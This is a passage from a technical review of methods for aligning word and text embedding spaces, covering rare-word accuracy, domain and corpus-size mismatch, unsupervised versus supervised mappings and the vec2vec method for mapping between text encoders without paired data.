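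Huang and colleagues also found more hubs among rare words. They counted a target word as a hub if it was the nearest neighbour of more than two queries, whereas in a one-to-one task it should be the nearest neighbour of exactly one.

To widen the margins, the researchers replaced the Procrustes objective with a hinge loss, which penalises a rotation unless the correct translation outscores every competitor by a set amount. This raised accuracy noticeably, mostly for rare words. To counter hubs, they replaced nearest-neighbour search with an assignment that spreads matches evenly over all target words while keeping the total similarity high.

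Suppose the mapped vector for "lien" has a cosine of 0.70 with the target "lien" and 0.72 with "levy", while the mapped vector for "levy" has a cosine of 0.75 with "levy" and 0.60 with "lien". Nearest-neighbour search returns "levy" for both. The assignment, which can use each target only once, matches both words correctly because the correct pairing has a total cosine of 1.45, compared with 1.32 for the reverse pairing.

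On rare words, the assignment helped more than the hinge loss and also beat CSLS, the correction for hubs that Conneau and colleagues introduced. Huang and colleagues concluded that hubs are the larger of the two problems. In translation, the gains were spread more evenly over frequencies. CSLS did notably better than the assignment from English to Finnish, which they attributed to Finnish word forms. One English word can have many Finnish counterparts, so it is less reasonable to require that every target word be used equally.

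Neither remedy makes a rare word's own vector more accurate. The hinge loss changes the rotation for the whole vocabulary, and the assignment only changes which candidate is chosen. The assignment doesn't help us measure how far apart two communities' uses of a term are, because it doesn't change the distance between the vectors.

Frequency can also help to find a word's translation. Kohli, Feng and colleagues (2024) observed in *How Lexical is Bilingual Lexicon Induction?* that a word and its translation tend to have similar frequency ranks, and that a strong translation model's wrong answers differed more in frequency from the query than the right answers did. Giving a ranking model the frequencies raised P@1 by an average of 2.4 points on seven language pairs from English, with 5,000 given word pairs. Like spelling, frequency gives little information about how people use the translation.

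### The same text, trained twice

Wikipedia and a web crawl contain different text, so a rare word may be used differently in each, and its vector may be more accurate in one than in the other. Denisová and Rychlý (2025), in *Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction without Lexical Data*, eliminated the difference in text as well. They trained fastText twice on about 170 million words of Czech Wikipedia, changing only the random starting numbers. They also put an "x" before every letter in the second vocabulary so that words could not be matched by spelling.

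They then tested 2,000 words from each of five frequency groups. Words in the rarest group occurred 6 to 712 times. With 300-dimensional vectors, VecMap matched essentially every word correctly. In most settings, its scores for the five groups were within one percentage point of each other. Gaps of 4 to 6 points appeared only when the vectors had 20 or 30 dimensions, and in those cases the middle groups did best.

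Rarity alone doesn't prevent a mapping from matching a word. In Denisová and Rychlý's experiment, as in the two English runs of Conneau and colleagues, both models were trained on the same occurrences of each word, so they shared any error those occurrences caused. The low scores in the other experiments must come from differences between the texts, including chance differences that remain when the subject is the same. Denisová and Rychlý rightly treat their figures as an upper bound for ideal data.

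Their result seems to conflict with several studies in which merely retraining a model changed a word's neighbours. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the New York Times. "International" occurred 106 times, yet on average two models agreed on only four of its ten nearest neighbours. Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018), in *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, also found non-negligible variation between runs with identical settings.

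Both findings can be true. P@1 only requires a word to be closer to its own counterpart than to any other word. Its list of neighbours can change even when this holds, because many words are at nearly the same distance and small shifts reorder them. The arts corpus is also tiny, with about 700,000 words. Still, the changed lists show an error that P@1 does not detect and that no rotation can remove.

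Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested how slight changes in the selection of documents affect word similarities. They used six collections, including opinions of two US federal appeals courts, and four training algorithms. For each combination they trained 50 models on identical text, 50 with the documents in a different order, and 50 on bootstrap samples, which draw documents at random with replacement, so some documents repeat and others are left out. Changing which documents were present added considerably more variation than changing their order, which added little, and the effect was stronger in smaller collections.

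Antoniak and Mimno trained embedding models on different samples of Ninth Circuit opinions. The closest words to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery in one model; jails, visits and pain in a second; and family members and parts of the body in a third. The researchers removed every word with fewer than 20 occurrences and chose their test words from those prominent in the main topics of each collection, so rarer legal terms would presumably vary more.

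They advise averaging similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples. This measures the uncertainty, but it can't add information that the documents don't contain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that needs no retraining for GloVe, an algorithm that fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. The method treats each word's vector as a distribution and estimates its spread from how poorly the vector reproduces the word's counts. With such estimates for two models, one could check whether the gap between a term's two vectors is larger than noise would produce.

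### Why some rare words are stable

Wendlandt and colleagues concluded that frequency is "not a major factor" in stability. Their regression, which predicted how many neighbours a word kept between two models, explained 30.1% of the variance with or without frequency as a predictor. Frequency alone explained less than 1%.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The regression covered 2,521 words that occur in all seven corpora, which range from sports reports to European Parliament debates, so it excluded most specialised terms. It was also linear in the number of occurrences, so it treated an increase from 5 to 55 like one from 5,005 to 5,055, although only the first should matter much. In a separate test on a small news corpus, rarer words were less stable, but stability also varied widely among words of middling frequency, which frequency can't explain.

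A medical study gives better reason to doubt that frequency alone determines how stable a concept's neighbours are. In *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, Lee and Sun (2019) trained word2vec three times on about 350,000 medical abstracts and measured how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours appeared in all three models. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurs 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" 32 times, yet both kept eight of their ten neighbours. More than half of the concepts that occur fewer than 100 times kept over half of their neighbours. Across all 25,491 concepts, the correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2.

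They explain this by how varied a term's contexts are. If a fraction $p_i$ of the words around a term are the word $i$, and there are $k$ different context words, the usual normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

The measure is 1 when all context words are equally common and close to 0 when a few dominate. Lee and Sun found a moderate correlation between it and stability. This suggests that the sampling-noise model, which gives every occurrence the same amount of noise, should give less to an occurrence of "knee joint operation" than to one of a word that appears in all kinds of contexts.

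That is encouraging for technical terms with a narrow use, but less so for a term such as "fairness", which occurs in many kinds of discussion. However, all three models saw the same 32 occurrences of "knee joint operation". Their agreement shows that training is repeatable, but 32 occurrences from another hospital's records might put the concept somewhere else.

### Rare forms of common words

A word can also be rare because it is an unusual form of a common one. For *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019), Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues built 40 dictionaries for five Slavic and five Romance languages, listing most inflected forms of each word. They tested three mapping methods on fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. The results below are for the best method, the one by Ruder and colleagues from the previous section.

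In every language pair, accuracy fell steeply as words became rarer. From Catalan to Portuguese, it was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. Conditions were favourable for this pair because the languages are closely related and fastText can use word endings.

Some verb forms failed even when the verb itself was common. From French to Spanish, singular nouns scored 56.7%, verbs in the third-person plural future 34.7% and plural imperatives 1.5%. Imperatives are rare in encyclopedia articles, and in French they usually look the same as a present-tense form, so a single vector has to represent both.

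To measure the choice of form separately from the choice of word, Czarnowska and colleagues repeated the test with only the forms of the correct target word as candidates. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 78.0% for French to Spanish and from 42.0% to 80.6% for Polish to Czech, so the mapping can often pick the right ending once it has the right word. When they added forms that never occurred in the training text, whose vectors were built only from letter sequences, the French–Spanish figures dropped to 26.7% and 47.9%, respectively.

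They also tried letting the method pair two words during training only if they had the same grammatical form. This improved accuracy for all the Romance pairs, including a 2.4-point gain for French to Spanish, but reduced it for some Slavic ones. Ukrainian-to-Russian accuracy fell from 68.4% to 61.1%.

English has few inflections, so rarity caused by splitting a word's occurrences among its forms matters less between two English models. Where it does matter, as with "indemnify" and "indemnifies", one could merge the forms before training to pool their occurrences. Merging doesn't solve the problem for a term that is rare in all its forms.

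### Rare words in the test dictionaries

The most widely used test dictionaries provide little evidence about the translation of rare words. Czarnowska and colleagues found that most entries in the MUSE dictionaries, which Conneau and colleagues built, are among the 10,000 most frequent forms of their language. In the twelve dictionaries they examined, the test sets contain only 3% of the forms of the verbs they include, and 20% of the test words are another form of a word in the training set. According to earlier work that Denisová and Rychlý cite, in many MUSE dictionaries over 30% of the pairs have the same spelling in both languages. A high P@1 on such a dictionary therefore mainly reflects performance on common words and shared spellings.

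A rare-word test that contains many names can also make rare words look easier or harder to translate than they are, depending on the corpora. In a test from German to English, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues measured a P@1 of 83.0% for names and 69.0% for common nouns when both models were trained on Wikipedia. When the German model was trained on web text and the English one on a mixture of sources, P@1 fell to 37.6% for names but only to 64.0% for common nouns. Wikipedia articles in two languages contain many of the same facts about a person or place, so a name appears in similar contexts in both. Without that overlap, little else ties a name to particular contexts, so its P@1 falls further than that of a common noun.

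One set of results appears to contradict the rest of the evidence on rare words. In *Combining Static Word Embeddings and Contextual Representations for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran unsupervised VecMap in both directions between English and German and between English and French. They used word lists from BUCC 2020, a shared task on bilingual dictionaries, which are divided into high-, middle- and low-frequency groups. Average P@1 over the four directions was 75.3% for high-frequency words and 76.2% for low-frequency words. With a supervised mapping, the averages were 75.5% and 77.3%.

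Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish that rarity is harmless. The BUCC test words had no published translations, so they looked up the answers in MUSE and could not score words it doesn't cover. Their "low frequency" words are evidently much more common than words that occur only three to five times. The low-frequency group may also contain a larger share of names and lookalikes, though the study doesn't break it down.

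The figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. Unsupervised VecMap scored 55.3% from English to German on the three groups pooled, but at least 67.2% on each group separately. A pooled score can't be lower than the score for every group, so the two tests must have differed in their words, answers or settings.

Zhang and colleagues also added vectors from mBART, a multilingual language model that produces a different vector for a word in each sentence, and averaged them over ten sentences per word. In the unsupervised test, this raised P@1 by 7.4 points for the low-frequency group and 3.4 points for the high-frequency group. Shared spelling may again be partly responsible, because mBART splits words into pieces from a vocabulary common to all its languages. Consistent with this, when they used a similar model, XLM, in their other tests, accuracy in most language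 pairs was highest with vectors from the first layer, which is closest to such pieces. In a separate test, using only one sentence per word removed the benefit, and truly rare words may not have ten sentences to average.

### Rarity in current language models

The experiments above mostly use word vectors from 2018 to 2021. Language models have since been trained on far more text, so a term that appears four times in a small corpus may appear thousands of times in their training data. Recent work indicates that the performance gap between rare and common terms has narrowed for some abilities but persists for others.

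*FreqBLiMP* (2026) takes pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, that differ in a single grammatical point, and replaces their common words with rare ones. Language models give the sentences with rare words a lower probability, as expected, but their accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence declines only modestly. For some contrasts, especially agreement endings, accuracy stays the same or improves.

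Knowledge of what particular words mean appears to be less secure. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave language models a noun to translate, along with a definition that contradicted its real meaning. The models adopted the false definition for 70.9% of frequent nouns, 75.3% of less frequent ones and 79.0% of rare ones. This may be because models have a weaker sense of what rare words mean, which a false definition can override more easily. The rate differed far more between models, from 24.7% to 98.0%, and usually varied less with the conditions in larger models. This flexibility can be useful in an agreement, since models would more often follow an explicit definition when the term is rare.

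The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls non-linearly as the relevant information becomes rarer, and that models often need disproportionately more data to learn a rare fact. Text encoders used to search documents have a similar problem. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites tests with simple factual questions in which encoder-based search did far worse than BM25, a formula that matches keywords, and handled mainly people and places common in its training data. Braune and colleagues found the same pattern with rare medical terms, for which plain spelling worked better than the embeddings.

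These four works all examine how models handle rare material, but none maps one model's space onto another's. Two current models trained on much of the same web text might map well onto each other even for rare terms, because they would share many of their errors, as the two Czech models did. A good match would then be weak evidence that either model represents the term correctly.

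## Experiments with different corpora, corpus sizes and training algorithms

The two Czech models in the previous section matched almost perfectly, but the same program had trained them on the same text. When two organisations each train a model on their own documents, both the text and the program will usually differ. Søgaard and colleagues tested how well the unsupervised mapping of Conneau and colleagues works despite such differences.

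The first experiment used conditions that suit the method: fastText skip-gram vectors trained on the English and Spanish Wikipedias with identical settings. P@1 on the test dictionary of Conneau and colleagues was 81.9%. Later experiments varied the subject matter of the texts, the amount of text and the training algorithm.

### Changing one condition at a time

To vary the subject matter, they used parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, and cut each corpus to 1.1 million sentences, the size of the smallest. The mapping from English to Spanish worked whenever both corpora came from the same domain. When the domains differed, as with English parliamentary proceedings and Spanish medical documents, P@1 was close to zero.

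Reducing corpus size alone also lowered accuracy. With the smaller Wikipedia corpora, P@1 from English to Spanish fell from over 81% to 46.5%. P@1 into Finnish and Hungarian was poor at this size even when the domains matched, so those two languages can't be used to measure how much a difference in domain lowers the unsupervised method's accuracy.

Small changes to the training settings had little effect. Widening the context window on the Spanish side from 2 words to 10 lowered P@1 by 0.6 percentage points, and changing the lengths of the letter sequences as well brought the loss to 1.7 points. But when Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with cbow instead of skip-gram, P@1 dropped from 81.89% to 0.00%. Cbow (continuous bag of words) predicts the middle word from its neighbours, the reverse of skip-gram. The cbow vectors did about as well as the skip-gram vectors on standard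 tests of Spanish word similarity, so they were not faulty in themselves.

Unlike the failures on rare words, these failures affect all kinds of words. Where the mapping from English to Finnish failed, it failed for nouns, verbs and adjectives alike, and for words of every frequency. A badly wrong rotation misplaces common words like "dog" as much as specialised terms. Differences between words appear only where the mapping works. From English to Spanish, for example, P@1 was 85.5% for adjectives, 80.9% for nouns and 66.1% for verbs.

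### Whether a good mapping exists

A score near zero may mean that no rotation aligns the two spaces, or that a good rotation exists but the unsupervised method didn't find it. To tell these cases apart, one can give the method some anchor pairs and see whether it then succeeds on the same vectors.

Søgaard and colleagues used all words spelled the same in both languages as anchors, then ran the same Procrustes refinement as before. The table gives P@1 in per cent for vectors trained on the full Wikipedias.

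| Languages | Unsupervised | Identically spelled words as anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |

In the last three rows, a usable mapping clearly exists, but the unsupervised method usually failed to find it. When the random seed was varied, about one run in ten produced scores for Estonian, Finnish and Greek on a par with Turkish. More text didn't solve the problem; P@1 for Finnish was still 0.0% with a web corpus of 1.7 billion words.

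Identically spelled words also gave what Søgaard and colleagues call decent performance in many of the mismatched domain combinations, so much of the collapse between domains was a failure of the search too. These anchors work even though some of them are false friends, which suggests that the refinement needs only a roughly correct start.

Still, 28% for Finnish is far below 83% for Spanish, and a better search would not necessarily close that gap. The Finnish Wikipedia supplied only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish, which may explain part of the difference. Other possible causes are the many forms of a Finnish word, which compete as translations, and a real difference in the shape of the two spaces.

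An experiment with smaller vectors also suggests that the search was at fault. With 40 dimensions instead of 300, the unsupervised method scored 15.3% for Finnish, 13.5% for Estonian and 24.2% for Greek, although accuracy for Spanish fell to 50.3%. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the larger vectors overfit to peculiarities of each language. Only one run in ten succeeded at 300 dimensions, so all three languages are unlikely to have improved by luck.

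The cleanest test of the algorithm's effect uses only English. For *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) drew two non-overlapping samples of over 400 million words each from the English Wikipedia and trained vectors with five algorithms. When the vectors came from different samples but the same algorithm, the unsupervised method matched at least 99.2% of the test words to themselves. With different algorithms, it matched none in any of the ten combinations.

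Procrustes with 5,000 given pairs scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the same ten combinations. So the algorithms produce spaces of nearly the same shape, and the whole loss was due to the search. These combinations had the same text on both sides, so the figures are an upper bound, as with the two Czech models.

Hartmann and colleagues could only partly explain the failure. Some algorithms spread their vectors in all directions, while fastText makes them point roughly the same way. This difference might let the discriminator distinguish the two sets of vectors before the mapping has improved. But the scores stayed at zero even when the researchers centred the vectors or gave them all the same length. In the failed runs, the discriminator's error dropped quickly and never recovered. The researchers think the mapping gets stuck in a local optimum, a poor solution that no small change improves,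 but they present the cause as an open question.

This is fairly good news for two parties who use different software. They need some anchor pairs, but they can choose them from the thousands of words that two models of English share. Researchers have since used vec2vec to map between text encoders with different architectures without any pairs, so whether the search fails without them also depends on the method.

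### Predicting success from the shape of the spaces

Søgaard and colleagues also proposed a measure to predict from the vectors whether the unsupervised method would work. It compares two graphs of nearest neighbours.

1. Link each word to its nearest neighbour. Suppose that in one space "treaty", "pact" and "contract" are all closest to "agreement", so the graph is a star with "agreement" at its centre. In the other space "pact" is closest to "treaty" instead, which gives the chain "contract", "agreement", "treaty", "pact".
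2. Write each graph as a matrix called the Laplacian, $L = D - A$. The matrix $D$ has each word's number of links on its diagonal, and $A$ has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each Laplacian, which describe how the graph hangs together. They are 4, 1, 1 and 0 for the star and 3.414, 2, 0.586 and 0 for the chain.
4. Count how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90% of the total. Both totals are 6, so the threshold is 5.4. The star needs three eigenvalues and the chain needs two. Let $k$ be the smaller number, here 2.
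5. Add up the squared differences between the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ of the two graphs:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_i - \mu_i)^2 = (4 - 3.414)^2 + (1 - 2)^2 \approx 1.34$$

Identical graphs have a $\Delta$ of 0, and larger values mean less similar graphs. For each pair of languages, Søgaard and colleagues computed $\Delta$ between ten random graphs of ten words and the graphs of their translations. $\Delta$ was between 2.07 and 3.98 for the five pairs on which the unsupervised method worked, and between 5.01 and 7.33 for the three on which it failed. Over all eight pairs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and P@1 was about $-0.89$.

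That correlation is strong, but it is based on only eight pairs, three of which have scores of practically zero. In the same results, the correlation with the accuracy of the mapping from identically spelled words is only about 0.69 in absolute value. The measure may therefore be better at predicting whether the search succeeds than how good the best mapping is.

$\Delta$ also doesn't depend on which word occupies which position. If "agreement" were the centre of the star in one space and "treaty" in the other, $\Delta$ would be 0, even though the two models place the terms differently. A low value therefore can't show that two communities use a term in the same way.

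Later results suggest that the measure detects only large differences. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained 25 spaces for each of three languages and mapped them onto English. Within a single language, the correlation between the eigenvalue measure and P@1 lay between −0.05 and 0.17, although a useful measure would give a clearly negative one. Relational similarity, the correlation of similarities among translation pairs described in the first section, did no better. For Ukrainian and Tamil, spaces with higher relational similarity tended to map less accurately. Two parties who want to know how well their models map onto each other should therefore test the mapping on known pairs.

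### A more robust search and its limits

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) replaced the adversarial step with a different starting point in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. Their method, the unsupervised version of VecMap, lists each word's similarities to all the other words in the same language and sorts them from high to low. The sorted list no longer shows which words the similarities belong to, so we can compare it across languages. The English "two" and the Italian *due* have similar lists, while *cane* ("dog") has a different one.

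Matching words by these lists gives a very poor dictionary, with only 0.52% of entries correct from English to Italian. But the resulting mapping gave true translations an average cosine of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random mapping, and this small advantage was enough to start from.

The method then alternates between fitting a rotation and building a new dictionary, with some changes that keep it from getting stuck:

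- At first it ignores a random 90% of the possible word pairs in each round, and it gradually lets more of them in.
- It uses only the 20,000 most frequent words of each language.
- It searches for translations in both directions and corrects for hubs with CSLS.

From English to Finnish, the method succeeded in all ten runs and averaged 32.6%. The earlier unsupervised methods never reached 2%, and the best supervised method in the comparison scored 32.9%. Without CSLS the method failed completely, and without the random omissions it became unreliable for Finnish. The English vectors came from web pages and the Spanish ones from news, yet the unsupervised mapping scored 37.3%, compared with 36.6% for the best supervised one. A good search can evidently succeed despite a moderate difference between corpora, at least when both sides use the same algorithm, as they did here.

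In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested this method on a much larger scale. They mapped each of 15 languages onto every other, for a total of 210 tasks. They scored each task by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right translation comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The unsupervised method failed on 87 tasks, with scores of 0.01 or less, including every task that started from Korean or Thai.

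They then started the same procedure with 500 or 1,000 translation pairs. It no longer failed on any task and beat the unsupervised version on all 210. From Finnish to Korean, for instance, the score rose from 0.000 to 0.192 with 500 pairs and 0.211 with 1,000. The pairs helped mainly by giving the repeated refinement a starting point, since the standard supervised mapping without refinement averaged only 0.071 with 1,000 pairs.

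Vulić and colleagues also repeated Søgaard and colleagues' domain experiment with the more robust method, which still worked only for English and Spanish, and only when the domains matched. With 500 pairs or identically spelled words, they report good solutions for every combination. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, likewise doubt that one can always learn good mappings with little supervision. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) extends the finding to whole sentences, whose translation deteriorated rapidly when the source and target texts came from different domains.

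*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) traces failures on distant languages to the starting dictionary. It finds that for these languages, the sorted similarity lists of words and their correct translations are not very alike. The starting vocabulary may also lack the translations of some words, so no search could find them. Both problems probably also arise between domains. Many of the most frequent words in a medical corpus are rare in parliamentary debates, and even shared words will have different similarity lists.

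### What a mismatch costs when the anchors are given

Two models of English always have anchor pairs, so the more relevant figure for them is the loss that remains with a supervised mapping. Marchisio and colleagues measured this loss before trying their own remedy. They mapped Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil onto English, using 6,000 to 7,000 pairs for the supervised mapping. The vectors for these three languages always came from news corpora of 8 to 15 million words, and only the English vectors changed. The table gives P@1 in per cent, averaged over five runs, in the order Bengali / Ukrainian / Tamil.

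| English vectors | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| 29 million words of news, same program | 15.2 / 14.4 / 11.6 | 13.2 / 12.6 / 3.2 |
| 29 million words of news, other program | 13.6 / 11.7 / 9.4 | 11.9 / 4.4 / 2.6 |
| 2.7 billion words of news, other program | 16.0 / 13.5 / 11.0 | 5.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 750 million words of web text, other program | 10.5 / 10.0 / 8.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

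Both programs train skip-gram vectors and differ only in how they carry out the training, but changing the program still lowered the supervised scores by about two points, a relative drop of between a tenth and a fifth. In the experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, quite different algorithms gave spaces that a supervised mapping matched almost perfectly. A likely reason is that the algorithms in that experiment were trained on identical and much larger English texts. On small corpora, the training algorithm may have more influence on a word's position in the space.

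The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of domain. Replacing news with web text lowered the supervised scores by 5.5, 3.5 and 2.6 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the accuracy. The comparison isn't exact because the web corpus was also smaller, though still far larger than the corpora it was paired with. The loss is substantial, but far smaller than the collapse in the unsupervised method's accuracy.

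In the German–English test described earlier, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found a smaller loss for common nouns but a larger one for names. German and English are closer to each other than the language pairs in the table, and the corpora were much larger.

Training on almost a hundred times more English news made the results in the unsupervised column worse. Bengali's five scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.0 around an average of 5.9, so some runs probably worked while others failed completely. Marchisio and colleagues found the worse results surprising and suggest that the better-trained English space was too different from the poorly trained space of the other language. A large organisation and a small one could have the same problem if they mapped their models to each other without anchors.

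All of these tests, even those on medical or parliamentary corpora, took their words from the general dictionaries of Conneau and colleagues rather than from specialised vocabulary. "Patient" and "motion" would be revealing test words because their dominant senses differ between medical and parliamentary text, but the studies report only averages. If most everyday words are used the same way across domains, those averages will understate the loss for words that are used differently.

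### Small corpora and short training

A low score between two languages can result from too little training text as well as from differences between the languages themselves. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard deliberately created poor training conditions. They mapped a fully trained English space onto Spanish, Arabic and Japanese spaces trained on increasingly large parts of those languages' Wikipedias, using given anchor pairs each time. Accuracy and the similarity between the spaces' shapes both rose with the amount of text.

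Rarer words needed more training text. For Spanish, accuracy on the 5,000 most frequent English words levelled off at one to two million sentences, while accuracy on words ranked between 10,000 and 50,000 kept rising until about ten million sentences (roughly 270 million words).

They repeated the experiment from English to English, which ruled out differences between languages as a cause. One space was trained on the full Wikipedia and the other on part of it. The mapping matched every frequent word to itself only once the smaller corpus reached a million sentences, and every less frequent word only once it reached five million. So the corpora of 1.1 million sentences in the domain experiment of Søgaard and colleagues were barely large enough for frequent words, and a legal department's contracts may well contain less text than that.

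The length of training had a similar effect. The researchers saved copies of a space during training and mapped each copy. When they mapped English to English, frequent test words matched perfectly after 400 million processed words and infrequent ones after 600 million, counting repeated passes over the same text. Longer training can't remove the sampling noise of a word that occurs four times, but it helps when the program has stopped too early.

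To separate the effect of corpus size from that of the language, they also cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of smaller ones and measured the mean reciprocal rank for translation from English. With about 409,000 words, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. The full Spanish Wikipedia had scored 0.572 with the same kind of training dictionary, so nearly all of Spanish's advantage over Quechua came from having more text.

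The comparison with Basque supports this less well. The gap between Spanish and Basque was 0.291 with the full Wikipedias and 0.251 with equal amounts of text. It shrank to 0.129 after the researchers also matched the topics and reduced every word to its base form, but that was because the Spanish score fell from 0.663 to 0.533. The Basque score didn't improve. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard attribute the remaining gap to the languages themselves, and that share looks larger than their general conclusion suggests.

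Matching the topics made little difference. Selecting Spanish articles to resemble the topics of the Basque Wikipedia changed the Spanish score from 0.662 to 0.663, and matching them to the Galician Wikipedia changed it from 0.680 to 0.669. Only the score for the tiny Quechua-sized sample changed much, from 0.037 to 0.081. A different mix of topics within one encyclopedia is a much milder change than going from parliamentary speeches to medical documents, which also changes style and word senses.

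### Training the spaces to match

All the methods so far accept the two spaces as they are. Marchisio and colleagues instead trained the vectors of one language so that the space would resemble a finished English one. Their program minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{SG} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ISO}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{SG}$ is the ordinary skip-gram loss, which measures how badly the vectors predict the text. $\mathcal{L}_{ISO}$ measures how much the shape of the space being trained differs from that of the English space, and $\beta$ sets how much this difference counts. In the supervised version used for mismatched data, the words of the training dictionary start with the vectors of their English translations. During training, the program finds the rotation that best aligns these words with their translations and penalises the remaining distance.

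The unsupervised version uses no translations. It takes the 2,000 most frequent words of each language, computes the similarity between every pair of words within each language, sorts the two lists of similarities and rewards a high correlation between them. This pushes the two spaces towards the same overall distribution of similarities, regardless of which word pairs they come from.

With English web text as the target, the supervised version raised P@1 from 10.5% to 15.5% for Bengali, from 10.0% to 17.3% for Ukrainian and from 8.4% to 10.9% for Tamil. The unsupervised version raised it from zero to 13.5%, 13.1% and 6.8% respectively, which is at least as good as the ordinary unsupervised mapping achieved with matching corpora for each language. *GRI* (2023) describes a later method of this type that also accounts for variants of related words, and reports stable results on the same data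 whether or not the domains differ.

However, the recovery may be limited to common words. Marchisio and colleagues report in a footnote that P@1 under domain mismatch was near zero on their development set, the words used for tuning, despite the success on the test set. They note that the test words are more common. The specialised terms in an agreement are closer in frequency to the development words, or rarer.

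Edmiston, Keung and Smith (2022) found a simpler remedy in *Domain Mismatch Doesn’t Always Prevent Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. They combined the two mismatched corpora, trained vectors on the result, and used these instead of random numbers as the starting point. This recovered a large part of the loss in three tasks, including unsupervised word translation. A word or name that appears in both corpora then starts from the same position in both embedding spaces, so it probably functions partly as an anchor pair. However, the parties would have to pool their texts or at least agree on a common starting model.

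Both remedies make it easier to find a word's counterpart, but they can hide a difference in meaning. Suppose two organisations start from the same general model and continue training it on their own contracts, where "material breach" is rare. Neither corpus would move the term's vector far, so the two vectors would still nearly coincide even if the organisations used the term quite differently. A penalty for differences in shape has a similar effect, because it pushes one model to place its terms as the other does. To compare how two communities use a term, it is safer to train the models independently on enough text, then fit the mapping from words that both communities use in the same way.

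## Tests on modern text encoders

Two organisations that store their documents as vectors from different text encoders may have no texts in common, so they lack the anchor pairs that a shared vocabulary provides for word vectors. Mapping without pairs has still produced some of the highest scores in the field on text encoders, although it had earlier failed between skip-gram and cbow word vectors. These scores are the best evidence that separately trained models generally produce embedding spaces with similar structure.

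### How vec2vec finds a mapping without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues introduced the vec2vec method with security in mind in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Someone who steals a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the encoder could translate the vectors into the space of a known encoder and work out what the documents are about.

Their main tests used five encoders that each output 768 numbers. An encoder is usually built on an existing language network, its backbone. GTR is built on T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and GTE, E5 and Stella on BERT. For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues drew two separate samples of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. One encoder embedded the first sample and the other the second, so the two encoders had no texts in common.

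Small neural networks carry the vectors of both encoders into a shared space and out again. Training adjusts these networks to meet four demands:

- Discriminators, like the one Conneau and colleagues used, should be unable to tell the two encoders' vectors apart in the shared space, or translated vectors from genuine ones in the target space.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should return almost unchanged.
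- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back should also return almost unchanged.
- The similarities among translated vectors should follow the pattern of the target space.

A mapping could meet the first demand by scrambling the topics, for example by sending passages about football to the region for chemistry, as long as the two clouds of points overlapped. If the scrambling were reversible, it would also meet the second and third demands. The fourth demand makes scrambling harder, because scrambling usually changes which passages are similar. From GTE to GTR, accuracy was 91% with the full method and 0% when the researchers removed the fourth demand, the third, or the discriminators in the shared space.

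The measure here is top-1 accuracy (the same as P@1), the share of translated vectors that were closest to the vector of their own passage among 8,192 passages. Vec2vec scored between 82% (from E5 to GTR) and 100% across all 20 directions between the five encoders.

Six of those directions barely test vec2vec, because each connects two encoders built on BERT. Unmapped vectors already scored 99% or 100% there, probably because the encoders started from the same BERT weights and kept roughly the same coordinates. In the other 14 directions, unmapped vectors scored 0% and vec2vec averaged 95%.

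Training is unreliable. Jha and colleagues started training 15 times for a pair of encoders with the same backbone and 15 times for a pair with different backbones. Within a fixed number of training rounds, 14 of the same-backbone runs reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of the different-backbone runs did. The published scores come from the best of several runs, and someone without any known pairs would need another way to recognise a good run. The method also needs a lot of text. When the researchers cut the GTE passages from a million to 50,000, the accuracy of translation from GTE to GTR fell from 92% to 81%, and with 10,000 passages it was 1%.

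### A simpler method based on clusters
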